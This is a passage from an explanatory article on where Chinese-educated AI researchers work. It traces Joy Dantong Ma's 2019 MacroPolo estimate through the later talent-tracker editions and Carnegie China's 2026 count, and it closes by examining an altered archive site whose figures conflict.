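The totals also make the relationship look closer than it is, because both countries publish so much. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, compared the number of joint papers and citations with the number expected if countries chose partners at random, given how much each one collaborates and cites overall. The United States and China work together less than expected, and the gap widened between 2000 and 2021. *One Venue, Two Conferences* (2022) describes a similar separation in whom Chinese and American researchers cite. It does not measure whether people who return to China keep citing American work, which would test Ma's view more directly.

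Her critics would say that mutual benefit is the wrong test. When a technology has military uses, a government may care more about its lead than about total progress, and an exchange that helps both sides can still shrink that lead. Manuel, Singh and Paine (2019) argued in *Compete, Contest and Collaborate* that China "systematically extracts" Western technology, legally through investment and open databases, and illegally through hacking and espionage. Such fears led to the China Initiative, under which the American government investigated Chinese researchers in the United States from 2018 to 2022, and which Gallo and colleagues note drew heavy criticism. *The Talent* also gives some support to the worry about losing a lead, since former fellows of Microsoft's Beijing laboratory later founded leading Chinese AI companies.

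Ma's count is a good argument against keeping Chinese researchers out altogether, because most of those who came to America were still there, and if they had been turned away, China would have had them instead. It is a weaker answer to worries about the minority who go home, because they can take back unpublished methods and practical experience, which a count of conference authors can't measure.

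## Did later counts confirm that most Chinese-educated researchers leave?

Ma's best-known finding was right about the 2010s but is now out of date. In MacroPolo's next count, of authors at NeurIPS 2019, about a third of the China-educated researchers worked in China, slightly more than the quarter in Ma's study. The share had passed half by 2022 and was 69% by 2025.

### The Global AI Talent Tracker

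MacroPolo published the first edition of the tracker in June 2020. It covers 675 researchers chosen at random from the authors at NeurIPS 2019, according to *Mapping AI’s Talent Pipeline*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. MacroPolo recorded the country of each researcher's first degree, graduate school and current workplace.

MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) reported that about 29% of the researchers in its sample had first degrees from China. Of these, 34% were in China and 56% were in the United States. Among those who had finished graduate school in the United States, 88% had stayed and 10% had gone back to China.

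The gap between Ma's 26% and the tracker's 34% may be due to chance. The tracker's sample included roughly 180 China-educated people, so its margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, and the plausible range for Ma's figure is 15% to 38%. The difference could also be real, because she pooled ten years of authors and the tracker used one year. MacroPolo's May 2019 article, which also used a single conference, reported 33%.

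Ma may have counted people by their employer's headquarters instead of where they worked, but the two methods gave similar results in the tracker's 2019 sample. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that 34% were in China and 37% were at Chinese institutions. The American share was 56% by either method.

The second edition, MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), used authors from NeurIPS 2022. MacroPolo called it a 2023 update, but the press covered it in March 2024. It reported that the China-educated share of authors had risen from 29% to 47%, and the share of all authors working in China from 11% to 28%.

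This edition did not report how many of the China-educated researchers had stayed in China. Even if everyone working in China had also studied there, retention would have been at most 28 divided by 47, or about 60%. Carnegie China later reported that it was 57%. Retention therefore rose by more than 20 points in three years, and the boom that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had little time to affect careers in that period.

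The change also reached the top of the field, where Ma had found few Chinese researchers in April 2019. Chinese researchers made up about 10% of the tracker's most elite group, roughly the top 2% of researchers, in 2019 and 26% in 2022, when Americans made up 28%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Four things you need to know about China’s AI talent pool* (2024). The United States was still by far the most common place for this group to work.

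Neither edition of the tracker credits Ma, and the evidence supports only calling her study a forerunner. The Paulson Institute described Matt Sheehan and Ishan Banerjee's first edition as "building on MacroPolo's analysis from 2018 and 2019", which includes her work, so she probably influenced the design. For the second edition, MIT Technology Review named Ruihan Huang and AJ Cortese as main authors. Its article opened with the findings of Ma's study and presented the tracker as an update of it, so readers could easily assume that the tracker was hers.

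### The researchers who were already in America

Sheehan returned to the first edition's data to see whether Chinese researchers were leaving the United States. The sample had included exactly 100 China-educated people at American institutions in 2019. In late 2025, he and Sophie Zhuang looked up where those 100 people worked. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere.

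With only 100 people, the true share who stayed could be from about 79% to 92%. That is still high for a period that included the pandemic, visa delays and the prosecution of Chinese scientists. It is also close to the long-term stay rate of about 90% among Chinese students who earn American doctorates. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

The ten who left were unusually influential. Two founded startups, two took senior jobs at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to China to start Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. American startups now build products on Kimi. A retention rate counts every researcher equally, but one person like Yang may matter more to China's AI industry than dozens of ordinary conference authors.

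Sheehan and Zhuang also saw signs that fewer new researchers were coming from China, though they called the data limited. Carnegie China's count the following year gave much stronger evidence.

### Carnegie China's count

On 23 September 2026, Damien Ma, the former head of MacroPolo, and Binyi Yang published a third edition of the tracker at Carnegie China. They found that 41% of the researchers in their sample worked in China and 34% in the United States, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* In 2022, 27% had worked in China and 46% in the United States. These 2022 figures differ slightly from those MacroPolo published, so Damien Ma and Yang appear to have recalculated them.

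The sample was far larger than before. NeurIPS 2025 had 25,677 authors. The study covered 10,280 of them, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese report on Damien Ma's Washington Post article. The career histories came from profiles that researchers fill in themselves on OpenReview, the website that handles the conference's submissions. Stan (2026) explained in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that AI tools processed the data and people checked the results.

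| Study | Who was counted | Conference years | China-educated researchers working in China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joy Dantong Ma, July 2019 | Estimate for all authors, probably from a small sample | 2009–2018 | 26% |
| MacroPolo, May 2019 | 69 authors with Chinese surnames | 2018 | 33% |
| MacroPolo, 2020 | 675 authors | 2019 | 34% |
| MacroPolo, second edition | A random sample of authors | 2022 | 57% (Carnegie's figure) |
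| Carnegie Endowment, 2026 | 10,280 authors | 2025 | 69% |

All five rows define a Chinese researcher mainly by where the person took a first degree, so the rise from 34% to 69% isn't due to a change in that definition. But the 2025 sample left out authors without full career histories, and people in China may be more or less likely than others to complete their profiles. For the true retention rate to be below half, China-educated researchers in China would have to be more than twice as likely to have a full history as those abroad. That seems improbable, though the rate could easily be a few points off.

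The Economist's separate count of the 2025 conference found that about half of the researchers had started out in China, up from 29% in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. Carnegie China's figure was 57%. The Economist's count confirms the increase, but suggests that Carnegie's sample may somewhat overrepresent China-educated researchers.

China's lead consists almost entirely of people it educated. In Carnegie's sample, 1,729 more researchers had first degrees from China than worked there. Combined with the percentages, this implies that about 5,900 had first degrees from China and about 4,170 worked there. Since 69% of the 5,900 had stayed, only about 100 of the researchers working in China had first degrees from other countries. The same arithmetic suggests that about two-thirds of the researchers working in the United States had first degrees from other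 countries.

Over two years, China tried to change this by introducing a visa for scientists and offering large research grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Carnegie China still counted 30 China-educated researchers in the United States for every American-educated one in China, down from 46 in 2022.

### How can both groups stay where they are?

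The share of researchers working in China doubled even though 87% of the Chinese researchers in America stayed there. This happened because the field grew so fast that newcomers now far outnumber the people MacroPolo counted in 2019.

NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 5,823 in 2025, about four times as many. The China-educated share of authors roughly doubled over the same period. If the number of authors per paper stayed the same, there were about eight times as many China-educated authors in 2025 as in 2019.

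Of those original 100, 34 were in China and 56 in the United States. Suppose that all of them still publish and that a tenth of the 56 returned to China. About 40 of the original group would then be in China. For 69% of the 800 to work in China, 552 would have to be there, including about 512 of the 700 newcomers. Retention could therefore double without a large return from the United States if about 73% of newcomers worked in China.

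Researchers who stay in China and those who leave probably split at graduate school. In MacroPolo's 2022 sample, 90% of the researchers who attended graduate school in China stayed there to work, as did 80% of those who attended in the United States. A student who can get a good doctorate in Beijing is thus likely to remain in China permanently. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek fits this pattern. Stanford HAI traced more than 200 of its researchers and found that over half had never left China for their education.

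Damien Ma and Yang suggest that more people stay because China's AI industry has more jobs and because American visa rules have become stricter, particularly for Chinese graduate students in science and engineering. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not test either. The explanation about jobs fits Joy Dantong Ma's 2019 argument that China trained people without giving them enough reason to stay.

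Researchers educated outside China also became less likely to work abroad. In 2019 nearly all Indian-educated researchers in the tracker had gone abroad, but by 2022 a fifth worked in India. Across all countries, the share of researchers working outside their country of origin fell from about 55% to 42%. Part of that drop comes from China's own growth, but even without the China-educated researchers, the share abroad fell from about half to about two-fifths. Beijing's policies and American rules aimed at Chinese students can't easily explain that decline, but the pandemic might, since it made moving abroad harder for everyone.

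The number of China-educated authors working abroad nearly doubled between 2022 and 2025, even though the share working abroad fell from 43% to 31%, because the conference more than doubled in size. The China-educated share of researchers in the United States also rose by four points from 2022, when it was 38% according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. If it is now about 42%, roughly a quarter of the China-educated researchers in the sample work in America, compared with Ma's estimate of 61%.

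### The altered archive pages

Readers who look up Ma's study online may find very different numbers. In 2025 the archived MacroPolo site showed her original article beneath the think tank's closure notice, which read "no new work will be published henceforth on this site". By 2026 the same address had new text. Its home page, *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, describes an "independent research platform" that still produces analysis, but doesn't name anyone who runs it.

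The site now has a page with almost the same title as Ma's article, *China's AI Talent Base Is Growing* (2024). The page is dated November 2024 and labeled "Originally published by MacroPolo, Paulson Institute". According to the page, 38% of top researchers were educated in China, and 11% of those still work there, down from 16% in 2019. None of these figures appear in Ma's article, and MacroPolo's own figure for 2019 was 34%, not 16%.

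The new numbers also conflict with one another. The home page gives the China-educated share as 47%. The article gives 72% as the share of researchers leaving China who go to America, but the site's tracker page gives it as the share of all China-educated researchers who do. If 11% stay in China and 72% of the rest go to America, only 64% of the total end up there.

A bigger problem is that the author and paper totals on the tracker page, *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, seem inconsistent. The page describes a count of all authors at three conferences and gives a total of 4,622 people, but it also gives a total of 9,087 accepted papers. That would be only about one author for every two papers, while NeurIPS 2025 alone had more than four authors per paper.

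Some of the numbers look like real MacroPolo results with the wrong labels, though this is a guess. In the 2019 sample, 11% of all researchers worked at Chinese institutions and 59% at American ones, and the altered site gives the 59% as current. The 38% matches the share of researchers at American institutions in 2022 who had Chinese degrees. A news report that credits 38% to the Paulson Institute may therefore be correct, as KrASIA's is, if it describes researchers in the United States.

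No available source shows who controls the site or whether that has changed since MacroPolo closed. The site and Carnegie China both label their trackers "Version 3.0", but their conclusions about whether Chinese researchers stay are opposite. Carnegie's tracker has named authors, one of whom ran MacroPolo, and a sample that fits the size of the conference. The reliable source for Ma's own figures is the July 2019 article on MacroPolo's original site, which matches the 2025 archive copy.
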